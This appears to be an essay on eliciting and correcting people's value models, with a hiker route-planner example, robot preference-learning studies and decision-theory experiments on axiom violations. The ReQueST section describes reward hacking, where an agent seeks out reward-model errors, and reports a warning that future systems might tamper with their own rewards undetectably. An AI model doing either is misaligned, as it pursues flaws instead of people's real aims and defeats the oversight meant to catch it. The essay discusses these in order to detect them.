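| She sets a hard limit of 3 extra points | c from 5 to 10, up to the limit | accept | accept |

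Changing an old answer can leave the model less certain. Once the hiker withdraws her "yes" to 1 point for 10 minutes, her remaining answers put no upper limit on c. The planner has to find one by offering more minutes per point, perhaps 1 point for 20 minutes.

When the hiker edits a weight, the planner can combine her figure with the fitted value so that her earlier choices still count. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, treat a stated weight as a noisy measurement, equal to the true weight plus a normally distributed error. Say the hiker's first two answers put c at 7.5, give or take 1.5, and she types in 13. If the planner treats her figure as accurate give or take 3 minutes, the combined estimate is 8.6. If it treats her figure as being as reliable as her choices, the estimate is about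 10.3. Daee and colleagues similarly treat a statement that a feature is irrelevant as correct with a certain probability.

In one simulation with only ten training examples, this kind of feedback eventually made the model fit those examples less well but predict new ones better. So a correction that worsens the fit to earlier answers isn't necessarily a mistake. But the study was about experts who help a model predict something external, and its simulated experts gave weights close to the true ones. People may know the weights of their own values less well. At 412 Food Rescue, the shelter director's hand-written rule matched his choices less well than the model fitted to them.

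Adding a feature makes the model more flexible but adds an unknown. If the routes with 5 extra points cross a river, the hiker's answers show only that 5c plus the penalty for crossing is more than 60 minutes. The penalty must be above 10 minutes if c is close to 10 and above 35 if c is close to 5, and it has no upper limit yet. The planner would need to ask about a river crossing on an otherwise easy route.

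People may also need to remove or merge features. *MAUD* (Humphreys and Wisudha, 1981) describes a program that lets users build their own list of features. Frances, who planned campaigns at an advertising agency, used it to choose between four cola commercials. She named the ways they differed and rated each commercial on the resulting scales. When her preferences on two scales looked alike, the program asked whether the scales meant similar things to her. She said "uninterrupted slogan" and "more exciting" didn't, so the program kept both. She said "more exciting" and "lots of action" did, and replaced them with a single scale, "involving". Otherwise, the model could have counted the same quality twice. The program couldn't have told from her ratings alone which scales to merge, because they looked alike in both cases.

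The strongest correction is a hard limit on risk. The hiker still trades risk for time below the limit, but no time saving would persuade her to exceed it. The planner can test the limit with an extreme offer, such as 5 points of risk to save a whole day. If she would accept, she has a steep curve rather than a limit. A planner that enforces the limit without testing it will never show her those routes again, so she will have no occasion to correct it.

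### What goes wrong when only the weights can change

Many systems can't make most of these repairs. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, learn which explanations of a Sudoku move people find easiest to follow. They describe each explanation by counts, such as how many filled cells and how many row, column or block rules it uses. The program shows two explanations, one of them the best according to its current weights, and the user picks one or says that she has no preference. If she picks one, the program updates the weights:

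new weights = old weights + η × (features of the rejected option − features of the chosen one).

The weights here are penalties, so the update raises the weight on whatever the rejected option had more of, and η sets the size of the step. Foschini and colleagues assume that preferences are linear, partly because the programs that search for the best explanation often can't handle nonlinear ones. Their update changes only the weights, so the model stays linear.

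Suppose the route planner worked this way, with a penalty of 1 per minute and 9 per point of risk, and η at 0.005. The hiker rejects a route that is 60 minutes shorter but 5 points riskier than the one she chooses, so the penalty per minute falls to 0.70 and the penalty per point rises to 9.025. A point of risk is now worth 12.9 minutes. The model now correctly implies that she would refuse 5 points of risk to save an hour, but it also implies that she would refuse 1 point to save 10 minutes, a trade she had accepted.

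If the planner asks her about that again, she accepts again, and c falls to 12.0. If it asks once more, c falls to 11.3, and the model gets both cases wrong, refusing the 10-minute offer and accepting the hour. No weights fit both answers, so the weights never settle as long as she keeps giving them.

The damage can also spread to trade-offs she never mentioned. Most of the first update came from lowering the penalty per minute, because minutes come in larger numbers than points. (Foschini and colleagues rescale features to deal with such differences.) If the planner also takes into account the price of a cable car, it will now pay 30% less to save her a minute, although she said nothing about money.

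A method that minimises total error, as UTA does, would give a poor answer here. Measured in minutes, the error is smallest when c is 12, which fits the hour exactly and misses her first answer by only 2 minutes. The five-point question determines the result because every change in c counts five times there and only once in the one-point question. The remaining error looks negligible, but the model now turns down every offer of 1 point for 10 or 11 minutes. If most of her walks involve choices like that, her correction has fixed a rare case but made the model wrong about the common ones.

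She may not notice, because the display now shows other cases. The precision of the fit can mislead the planner too. After she refused 5 points for 40 minutes, the range for c shrank from five minutes to two. If she refused because of a hard limit, the estimate became less accurate even though it looked more precise.

This follows from the arithmetic, but how much damage it would do with real preferences is an open question. An easy partial safeguard is to run the new model, after every refit, on all the answers and implications the person has already approved, and show them any that it now reverses. With c at 12, the planner would tell the hiker that it is about to start refusing 1 point for 10 minutes. If she objects, it should change the form of the model, not the weight.

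## Which cases should people be shown?

The route planner in the last section could calculate thousands of implied choices, but the hiker will look at a few dozen at most. Suppose the planner has narrowed c, the number of extra minutes she would walk to avoid one point of risk, to between 8 and 10. Suppose also that she refuses any route that adds more than 3 points of risk, a limit that no value of c can express. Whether her answers reveal this limit depends on which offers she sees.

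| How the planner picks an offer | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer should narrow c down the most | 10 points for 90 minutes | She refuses, and the planner concludes, for no good reason, that c is above 9 |
| The model rates the route very highly | 6 points for 3 hours | She refuses, which no c from 8 to 10 can explain |
| A few offers together pin c down | 1 point for 10 minutes, 5 points for 40 | The planner predicts both answers and misses the limit |
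| At random from her usual walks | 2 points for 30 minutes | She accepts, as the planner predicted |

Only the three-hour offer exposes the limit. But it wouldn't help determine whether c is 8 or 10, since both values imply that she accepts.

### Questions that narrow the model down

Robots that learn preferences from comparisons often choose their questions by expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should, on average, reduce uncertainty about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference:

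information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known.

Both terms are in bits. A yes-or-no answer has 1 bit of uncertainty if yes and no are equally likely, and none if the answer is certain. The first term is large when the robot can't predict what the person will say. The second is large when the person herself would hesitate, so subtracting it penalises questions that are hard to answer.

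Suppose the planner thinks c is equally likely to be 8 or 10 and, as before, 5 minutes count as one unit of utility. It could offer 1 point for 9 minutes. If c is 8, accepting leaves the hiker a minute better off, and she accepts 55% of the time. If c is 10, accepting leaves her a minute worse off, and she accepts 45% of the time. Even someone who knew c could barely predict her answer, so the answer gives the planner an expected 0.007 bits of information about c. If the planner instead offers 10 points for 90 minutes, the gains and losses are ten times larger. She then accepts 88% of the time if c is 8 and 12% if c is 10, and the expected information rises to 0.47 bits.

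Bıyık and colleagues argued against an older rule, volume removal, which picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights, regardless of how hard it is to answer. To learn how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, a robot using this rule might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The rule even gives its best possible score to a question with two identical options. Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in 15 people who answered questions about simulated robots and 12 who worked with a real one. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

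The measure also gives a stopping rule. The robot should stop asking questions once no remaining question is valuable enough to justify the time or other burden of answering it.

All of this assumes that the model has the right form. The 10-point offer is worth more than sixty times as much as the 1-point offer only if the hiker trades risk for time in the same way at 10 points as at 1. She doesn't, because she has a limit, so her refusal is worth nothing. In a linear model, information gain tends to favour large differences between options, which may be where the model fails.

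It also overlooks errors that the model is confident about. A robot that has learned from poor demonstrations may be confident about a feature that the teacher never attended to. Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) corrects for this before the robot asks anything. The robot first uses the method from their earlier work on carrying coffee to work out which features the person taught well. It keeps its estimates for those features, discards its estimates for the badly taught ones, and gives near-zero weight to features that a language model judges irrelevant. Information gain then favours questions about the badly taught features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there. In simulations, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

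The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks her to concentrate on them. In a user study, the corrected starting point and the explanation each helped the robot recover people's rewards, and each helped more when combined with the other. But the explanation could make other errors harder to find. If both options carry the cup too close to a laptop, and the robot is already confident about laptops, its explanation directs her attention to other features. Even if she notices the problem, she can't report it by choosing one of the two options.

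### Questions that show what the robot has learned

An informative question can give people the wrong idea of what a robot knows. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) describe a robot that puts away dishes. It has learned to stack them but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question offers a choice between carrying a plate low and putting it on the stack, and carrying it high and never reaching the stack. Someone watching would reasonably think the robot is still unsure about stacking.

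A purely revealing question would show two plates that both end up on the stack after travelling at varying heights. But if one plate goes low then high and the other goes high then low, their average height is the same, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. A compromise is to compare a plate that stays low with one that starts high and comes down to the stack.

To find such questions, the robot keeps track of its own belief about the person's weights and of what the person probably thinks it has learned. It summarises what it has learned as z, the average and spread of each feature in the behaviour it would currently produce. The model of the person is that she expects the options in a question to have the same averages and spreads as z:

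P(question given z) ∝ exp(−‖(averages and spreads of the options) − z‖²).

For the dishes, z might be a stacking distance of 0 with no spread, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question with both plates on the stack, carried at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches z exactly. If one plate lands at a distance of 1, the average and the spread of the stacking distance both rise to 0.5, and the question is only 61% as likely. Three such questions in a row are only 22% as likely as three exact matches, which gives her good reason to doubt that the robot has learned to stack.

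The robot asks the question with the highest total of

information gain + λ × (how strongly the person would then believe in the true z),

where λ sets how much revealing matters. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions gradually turn into displays of what it knows.

Habibian and colleagues first tried this on 100 simulated people in each of two settings, a robot arm and a car. With the combined rule, the robot learned about as fast as it did with purely informative questions, and it kept the simulated people about as well informed as it did with purely revealing ones. The first section's finding that purely informative questions reveal no more than random ones comes from these simulations. But the simulated people interpreted questions by the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so the simulations show that the two aims are compatible, not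 that real people interpret questions this way.

Two online surveys with 50 people each provide some evidence that revealing questions show people what a robot is unsure about. In the first, people watched sets of three revealing questions and correctly identified the features the robot was unsure about, but the survey didn't compare these with informative questions. The second found no significant difference between questions that varied several features at once and questions that varied one at a time, although there were only three features in total.

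Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions from each rule per task. They rated the combined rule's questions as easier and more revealing (p < .01). Their ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly between rules, though a study of ten people could easily miss a modest difference.

A second study with ten new people tested whether this understanding was useful. In one task, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the combined rule, people recognised that it had learned the other two features but not the cup. After twelve informative questions, they were unsure whether it had learned any of the three. In another task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six questions with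 the combined rule, but with informative questions they never felt confident enough to stop and answered all twelve.

These questions helped people judge the robot's progress but were less suited to correcting the robot, because people could only pick one of the two options or say "I don't know". If both plates had landed in the wrong place, people would have seen the mistake but had no way to report it.

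Some later methods separate showing from asking. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes robots that show people the behaviour they have learned after each round of teaching. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), the teacher chooses the comparisons. A robot that chooses comparisons without knowing the answers gains at most 1 bit from each on average, whereas a teacher who knows the goal can choose one that rules out three quarters of the possibilities, which gives 2 bits. To do that, she needs to know what the robot has already learned, and she can easily lose track when several people take turns teaching. The robot therefore shows her a pair of behaviours and which of them it has learned to prefer. It chooses a pair that either summarises what it has learned or corrects what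 it estimates to be her biggest misconception about what it has learned.

In a study where 101 people took turns with a simulated teacher to teach a robot, the corrective pairs brought the robot closest to the true reward. When only the improvement from people's own teaching was counted, the corrective pairs did better than no information but not better than the summary. The simulated teacher already knew the true reward, so the study tested how to teach a known goal and is only indirect evidence about how to discover what someone values.

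### Cases where the model is likely to be wrong

If a model rates some behaviour very highly, the rating may be a mistake, and an agent that follows the model will seek out exactly those mistakes. This is called reward hacking. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed a method called ReQueST to catch it before the agent acts. The method generates imaginary behaviour with a learned simulator and asks the person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of behaviour:

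- Behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, to settle uncertain cases.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch false positives.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to check that the model has the right idea of what is unsafe.
- Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far, to fill gaps in the data.

In one test, an agent started in the lower left corner of a map, with a goal up and to the right and a trap beyond it. From a few demonstrations, the reward model wrongly learned that moving up and to the right is good even past the goal, so the first behaviour with high predicted reward ended in the far corner. After the user labelled that corner neutral, the examples clustered inside the goal. When the researchers then started the agent from the opposite corner, it never entered the trap. Agents trained only on real behaviour near the original starting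 point failed 75% of the time.

The users were simulated, and when the agent was tested from its original starting point, the method did the same as ordinary training or worse. The map task also didn't show that high-reward examples were necessary. When Reddy and colleagues left out one kind of behaviour at a time, performance fell only when they left out the uncertain cases. In a car-racing game, leaving out the low-reward examples hurt performance most. The examples the program invents also have to be realistic, since people can't label behaviour they can't make sense of.

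*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring an arena to provide data for the simulator. They spent another ten hours rating 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 clips that the first reward model had scored especially high or low. The resulting agent had 3 to 20 times fewer falls off the edge than a standard agent, which had to learn by falling. It collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the choice of those 200 clips contributed.

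Sometimes a designer writes the reward function herself. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Alice writes a reward for a robot without having lava in mind, and the robot drives into some. The paper points out that a reward with a penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in the lava-free places she had considered. Her reward is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

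*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses this idea to choose which situation to show a designer next. The method works out which true rewards could have led her to write the weights she did, given the situations she has seen. It then shows her the new situation that should best distinguish between those rewards, and she revises her weights.

They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who designed rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. Over four rounds, the program chose new situations by information gain, at random, or by how close the other cars and obstacles were. Choosing by information gain led to rewards with the fewest violations, such as collisions, in new situations. Crowded roads were less useful, probably because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. In one case the program found, the car crashed on a nearly empty road.

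Some of the failures broke none of the researchers' seven rules for good driving. For example, an automatic check for collisions would have missed a case where the car narrowly avoided one. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to correcting a value model, because the experts saw what their stated weights led to and then changed them. It doesn't test whether people without the experts' training could do the same. He and Dragan warn that the method can miss failures if the situations available during development differ greatly from those the car will meet.

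### A short test for a finished model

When a model is finished, people may only want to know whether it is right. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that can check this. Each correct answer rules out some weights, but often only ones that earlier answers had already eliminated. For example, once a planner has accepted 1 point for 10 minutes and refused 5 points for 40, asking whether it would accept 1 point for 5 minutes adds nothing, because those answers already show that its c is above 8.

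In a small grid world with a goal, dry land and water, two questions were enough to prove that a robot's values were right. One checked that it preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it preferred dry land to water. Two questions are enough only if the robot always acts on its reward and that reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester shares. A model with the wrong form can pass a short test and still be wrong. With c at 9, a planner would pass the hiker's two-question test but would still accept 5 points to save her an hour, which she would refuse.

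Brown and colleagues show that testers who can only ask a robot what it would do in particular situations can never be certain about it, since it might act differently the next time. People who can't write down their own reward can instead answer comparisons, which a program can turn into a test. In a driving simulation with simulated people, the program reduced one set of 100 comparisons to six questions, which correctly classified every reward the researchers tried. In a pilot with real people's answers, the test was right 72% of the time.

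### What random checks can show

Random checks don't depend on the form of the model. Draw n cases at random from those the person will face, show her what the model would choose in each, and count her corrections. If the model is wrong in a proportion p of cases and she notices every error, the chance that she corrects nothing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate still plausible after n clean cases:

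p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean cases | Error rate could still be (95% confidence) | Time at 10 seconds a case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 10 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 50 minutes |

A model that is wrong about one choice in seven would still get 20 approvals in a row almost 5% of the time, so such a streak is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the person corrects one of the 20, the 95% upper bound on the model's error rate rises from about 14% to about 22%.

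The bound covers only the kind of cases in the sample. Suppose 2% of the hiker's usual routes cross a river and the planner is wrong about all of those. A random sample of 59 usual routes has a 30% chance of including none of them. If she then moves to a valley where half the routes cross a river, the planner will be wrong about at least half the routes there. The bound also counts all errors equally, whether they delay her by ten minutes or put her life at risk.

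It also doesn't cover errors that she can't recognise. If she notices only half of the planner's errors, 59 clean cases are still consistent with a true error rate of 10%. If she can't judge a certain kind of case at all, showing her more of them won't help. Rahtz and colleagues note that ReQueST has the same limit, because it works only if people can recognise unsafe behaviour. They warn that future systems might tamper with their own rewards in ways that people can't detect.

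The arithmetic also fails if the system chooses the test cases. A planner that shows only offers on which all its remaining models agree could collect 59 approvals while being wrong about many other offers. Cases chosen to expose errors bias the estimate the other way, so a model that gets 5 out of 20 of them wrong isn't necessarily wrong about a quarter of all choices. Even a system that chooses its questions well therefore needs to be tested on a random sample of cases that it didn't select and doesn't use for fitting. Market researchers similarly hold back some choices in conjoint analysis, which infers what people value in a product from their choices between versions of it.

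Once the hiker corrects a case and the planner refits its model, that case can no longer be used as a test, so the next check needs a fresh sample. Repeating the check until it finds no errors also weakens the guarantee. If the error rate stays at 5% through five rounds of attempted fixes, with 59 new cases checked in each round, there is a 22% chance that at least one round will find no errors.

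## Do people revise their choices when shown that they conflict?

In 1952, at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical choices to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose answers broke an axiom of the theory of rational choice he was working on. Savage discussed the problem two years later in *The Foundations of Statistics*, using a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

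| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage at first preferred Gamble 1, which guarantees a fortune, and Gamble 4, which offers a much larger prize than Gamble 3 at almost the same odds. Then he noticed that within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles. Without those tickets, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He decided he preferred the certain money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

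In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1, and $500,000 a utility of v. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

v > 0.10 + 0.89v,

which means that v is above 0.909. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have 0.10 > 0.11v, which means that v is below 0.909. No value of v fits both answers, just as no value of c fitted all of the hiker's.

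Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a fortune they could have had for certain. Someone who takes Gamble 4 and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with Gamble 3 either. Caring about this difference isn't an arithmetic mistake.

Like Savage, people in the experiments below responded to conflicts among their own judgements, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people would respond to the choices a value model implies.

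### Principles and cases

Savage kept the principle and changed a choice, but he could have kept both choices and given up the principle. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that people justify rules of reasoning by adjusting the rules and their particular inferences to fit each other. John Rawls later applied this idea to justice and called the end state reflective equilibrium. When a principle clashes with a judgement about a case, a person may give up either one, depending on which still seems right after thinking about both. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements fit together, though a new case can upset it.

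In the food-donation study, the shelter director kept his written rule, while staff member F3 gave up hers. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) cites an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that the same person can side with a rule in one conflict and with her particular choice in another, without abandoning either in general.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010. A researcher explains an axiom to someone, shows her that her choices violate it, and sees whether she changes them. If she does, she considers the original choices irrational. If she stands by them, they are rational for her, even if another person would regard the same choices as mistakes.

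The test is easy to run but hard to interpret. A person can pass it by keeping her choices only because she didn't understand the explanation, or fail it by changing them to please the researcher.

### Early experiments with arguments

Benjamin and colleagues review the early experiments. In a study published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make choices that tested five postulates of decision theory. The executives read arguments for and against the postulates, discussed them with him for about half an hour, and could then revise their choices. Most choices agreed with the postulates either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives.

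In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money. Those whose answers violated Savage's axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those whose answers obeyed it read an argument for Allais's position. When everyone answered again, the most common response was still to violate the axiom.

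In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed people both arguments before they chose. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as the axiom requires. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch in 1979, when they asked people to rate 20 rules for making choices. People typically gave higher ratings to rules that conflict with standard theory, but their choices often contradicted their ratings. So the principles a person accepts and the choices she makes seem to be poor guides to each other.

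### Two of a person's own answers, side by side

In their study of imaginary retirement investments, Benjamin and colleagues presented the same decision in several ways instead of giving arguments. One plan, for example, gives a 50% chance of an even gamble between $225,000 and $108,000 a year, and a 50% chance of an even gamble between $108,000 and $52,000. The same plan can be described in a single step, as a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. When the researchers described two such plans in two steps, 25% of students chose the first plan, compared with 43% when they described both plans in one step.

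If a student's answers differed, the researchers put both on one screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. The student could then change one answer, both or neither. As a placebo, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed.

The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the placebo pairs, so being asked to reconsider wasn't enough to make them change their answers. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the pairs that could conflict. Violations of transitivity fell further, from 38.1% to 5.3% of the possible cases.

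The exception was an axiom that requires people to make the same later choice whether or not they have already turned down a safe alternative. Suppose a student takes a risky investment, is unlucky, and must choose between $72,000 a year for certain and an even gamble between $108,000 and $52,000. Her choice shouldn't depend on whether she could have had a certain $100,000 at the start. Students violated this axiom in 13.9% of possible cases at the beginning and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that having turned down the $100,000 changes which outcomes feel like losses. But their simple model of this idea predicts that people take more risk after turning down the safe option, and about as many students took less risk as took more.

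Removing a conflict doesn't necessarily bring someone closer to what she wants, because changing either answer removes it. A better sign is whether she reaches the same answers on another day. Students' initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their revised choices matched 72.2% of the time. This suggests the revisions were not arbitrary, but the improvement is much smaller than the fall in inconsistency.

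The students' explanations leave a similar doubt. When they revised a conflicting pair, 46% of their explanations were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% were that answering all these questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms, but the second could mean either that a student had come to understand her preferences better or that the procedure had given her new ones. When students left a conflict alone, the most common explanation, at 57%, was that the two situations really were different.

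### Choosing a rule before making the choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know which principles people accept before they see that their own choices violate them. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted a rule to make certain choices for them or would rather choose themselves. The choices were between gambles for real money. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and six were control axioms, which reverse them. The control version of transitivity, for instance, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. People accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time.

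Next, they chose between gambles that earlier experiments had found likely to make people break the rules. Under one rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing an option someone rejected shouldn't change her choice. Suppose a person chooses a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. The $7 gamble is plainly worse than the $10 gamble, and its presence may make the $10 gamble look better. If she switches to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 gamble is removed, she has broken the rule.

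Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and let them change a choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Changed a choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
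|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing a rejected option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two gambles share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
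| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chances of winning more | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six control axioms | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still left a conflict.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many axiom violations are mistakes by people's own standards. In support of this, people who resolved a conflict with a standard axiom mostly changed their choices, while those who resolved a conflict with a control axiom mostly dropped the axiom.

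However, people left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, perhaps partly because some were tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for themselves cost $1, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

The researchers also ran an online experiment on independence with 500 people, and its results are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. At least some revisions therefore seem to happen because people are willing to follow whatever rule they are shown.

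People who did worse on a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, sided with the axiom more often. Those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If changing a choice simply showed that someone understood the axiom, one would expect people with higher scores to side with it more often.

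### What happens when both sides get an argument

More recently, researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people and real payments. Sixty people violated Savage's axiom and 87 obeyed it. The 60 then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to obeying the axiom. The 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to violating it. The number of people violating the axiom therefore rose from 60 to 61.

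The violations did become more systematic. Before the arguments, people broke the axiom about equally often in each direction. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed the pattern that Allais defended.

If the researchers had shown an argument only to people who violated the axiom, they would have recorded 32 corrections and might have concluded that most violations are mistakes. A system that flags only inconsistent answers has the same problem, because it never gives consistent people a reason to reconsider.

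### Some axioms get more support than others

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) suggests that the experiments disagree partly because researchers pool very different axioms. It reanalyses Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data one axiom at a time, testing whether people who had accepted and broken the axiom changed their choices more than people who had accepted and broken its opposite.

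The difference was clear only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. People removed an average of 71% of their violations of the latter and 17% of their violations of its opposite. Bayle and colleagues found no significant difference for the other four axioms, but that doesn't show that people reject all four. For example, so few people accepted the opposite of consistency that there were only seven conflicts to compare with.

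They then ran a preregistered replication with 451 people online, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. The result held up, with people removing an average of 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite, but they left most of their violations uncorrected. Another reason for caution is that 51% of participants accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the original laboratory experiment. Under that rule, someone who picks one gamble from three must then reject it when only two remain. It's hard to see why anyone would want this, so it's likely that many participants didn't understand the rules or weren't paying attention.

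Bayle and colleagues think complexity may explain why people revise their choices to follow some axioms more often than others. Dominance, independence and branch independence involved mixtures of gambles, which are hard to think about, and people may not recognise a violation even when it is on the screen. Dominance fits this explanation well, because few people would knowingly choose worse chances of winning money. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 90% of people accepted dominance, more than any other rule, but it was the rule they were least likely to change their choices to follow.

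The evidence on independence is less clear. Bayle and colleagues interpret its persistent violations as a rejection of the axiom, but they also suggest that people fail to see that they are violating it. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. The retirement study by Benjamin and colleagues gives some support to the second. They broke independence down into simpler axioms, and by the end of the second session students violated all but one much less often than at the start.

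### Are most violations deliberate?

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design in several ways and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used four axioms, along with gambles that might give people a reason to violate those axioms. In one problem, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100 that determines what each gamble pays.

| Number drawn | 1 to 18 | 19 to 38 | 39 to 80 | 81 to 100 |
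|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles are decided by the same random number from 1 to 100, and both have a 20% chance of paying €30. Gamble A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Gamble B only 38%, so A is the better choice under the dominance axiom. But if someone takes A and the number is above 80, she gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. If she wants to avoid that regret, she may prefer B.

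The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms, giving 948 cases. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. In 59% of cases, the person never violated the axiom, and another 16% were hard to classify. Of the remaining 240 cases, about 70% were intentional and 30% mistakes. Mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common for dominance, but intentional violations were clearly more common for the other three axioms.

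The word "intentional" may overstate how much thought went into these choices. In about 71% of the intentional cases, people did not accept the axiom at either the beginning or the end. Their violations could be classed as intentional if they changed nothing, but as mistakes only if they went back and changed a choice. Violations by people who were tired or confused would therefore tend to be classed as intentional. The other 29% are stronger evidence of deliberate rejection, because these people first accepted the axiom and then rejected it.

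### Why the experiments disagree

The largest difference between the studies that the researchers could measure directly was whose violations they counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had accepted an axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues limited their own data in the same way, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. It fell from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. This restriction excludes the people most likely to reject an axiom, but also those who didn't understand it.

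Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment included control axioms, which were opposites of the standard ones, to catch people who agree with anything. These may have made the standard axioms look better, because almost any sensible rule looks attractive next to its opposite. Acceptance was at least 82% for all six standard axioms. Herweg and colleagues left out the controls, and acceptance ranged from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. The two experiments also explained the axioms differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the controls.

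Wording could also affect whether people revise their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck called the axioms "rules" and told people when their choices were inconsistent with one. Herweg and colleagues called them "choice assistants" and told people only which option the assistant would have chosen. Even the retirement study joined the two conflicting choices with "but" ("In one question you chose ... but in another question ..."). Benjamin and colleagues later recommended using "and" instead, because "but" hints at an error. None of these experiments randomly varied the wording, so its effect is unknown.

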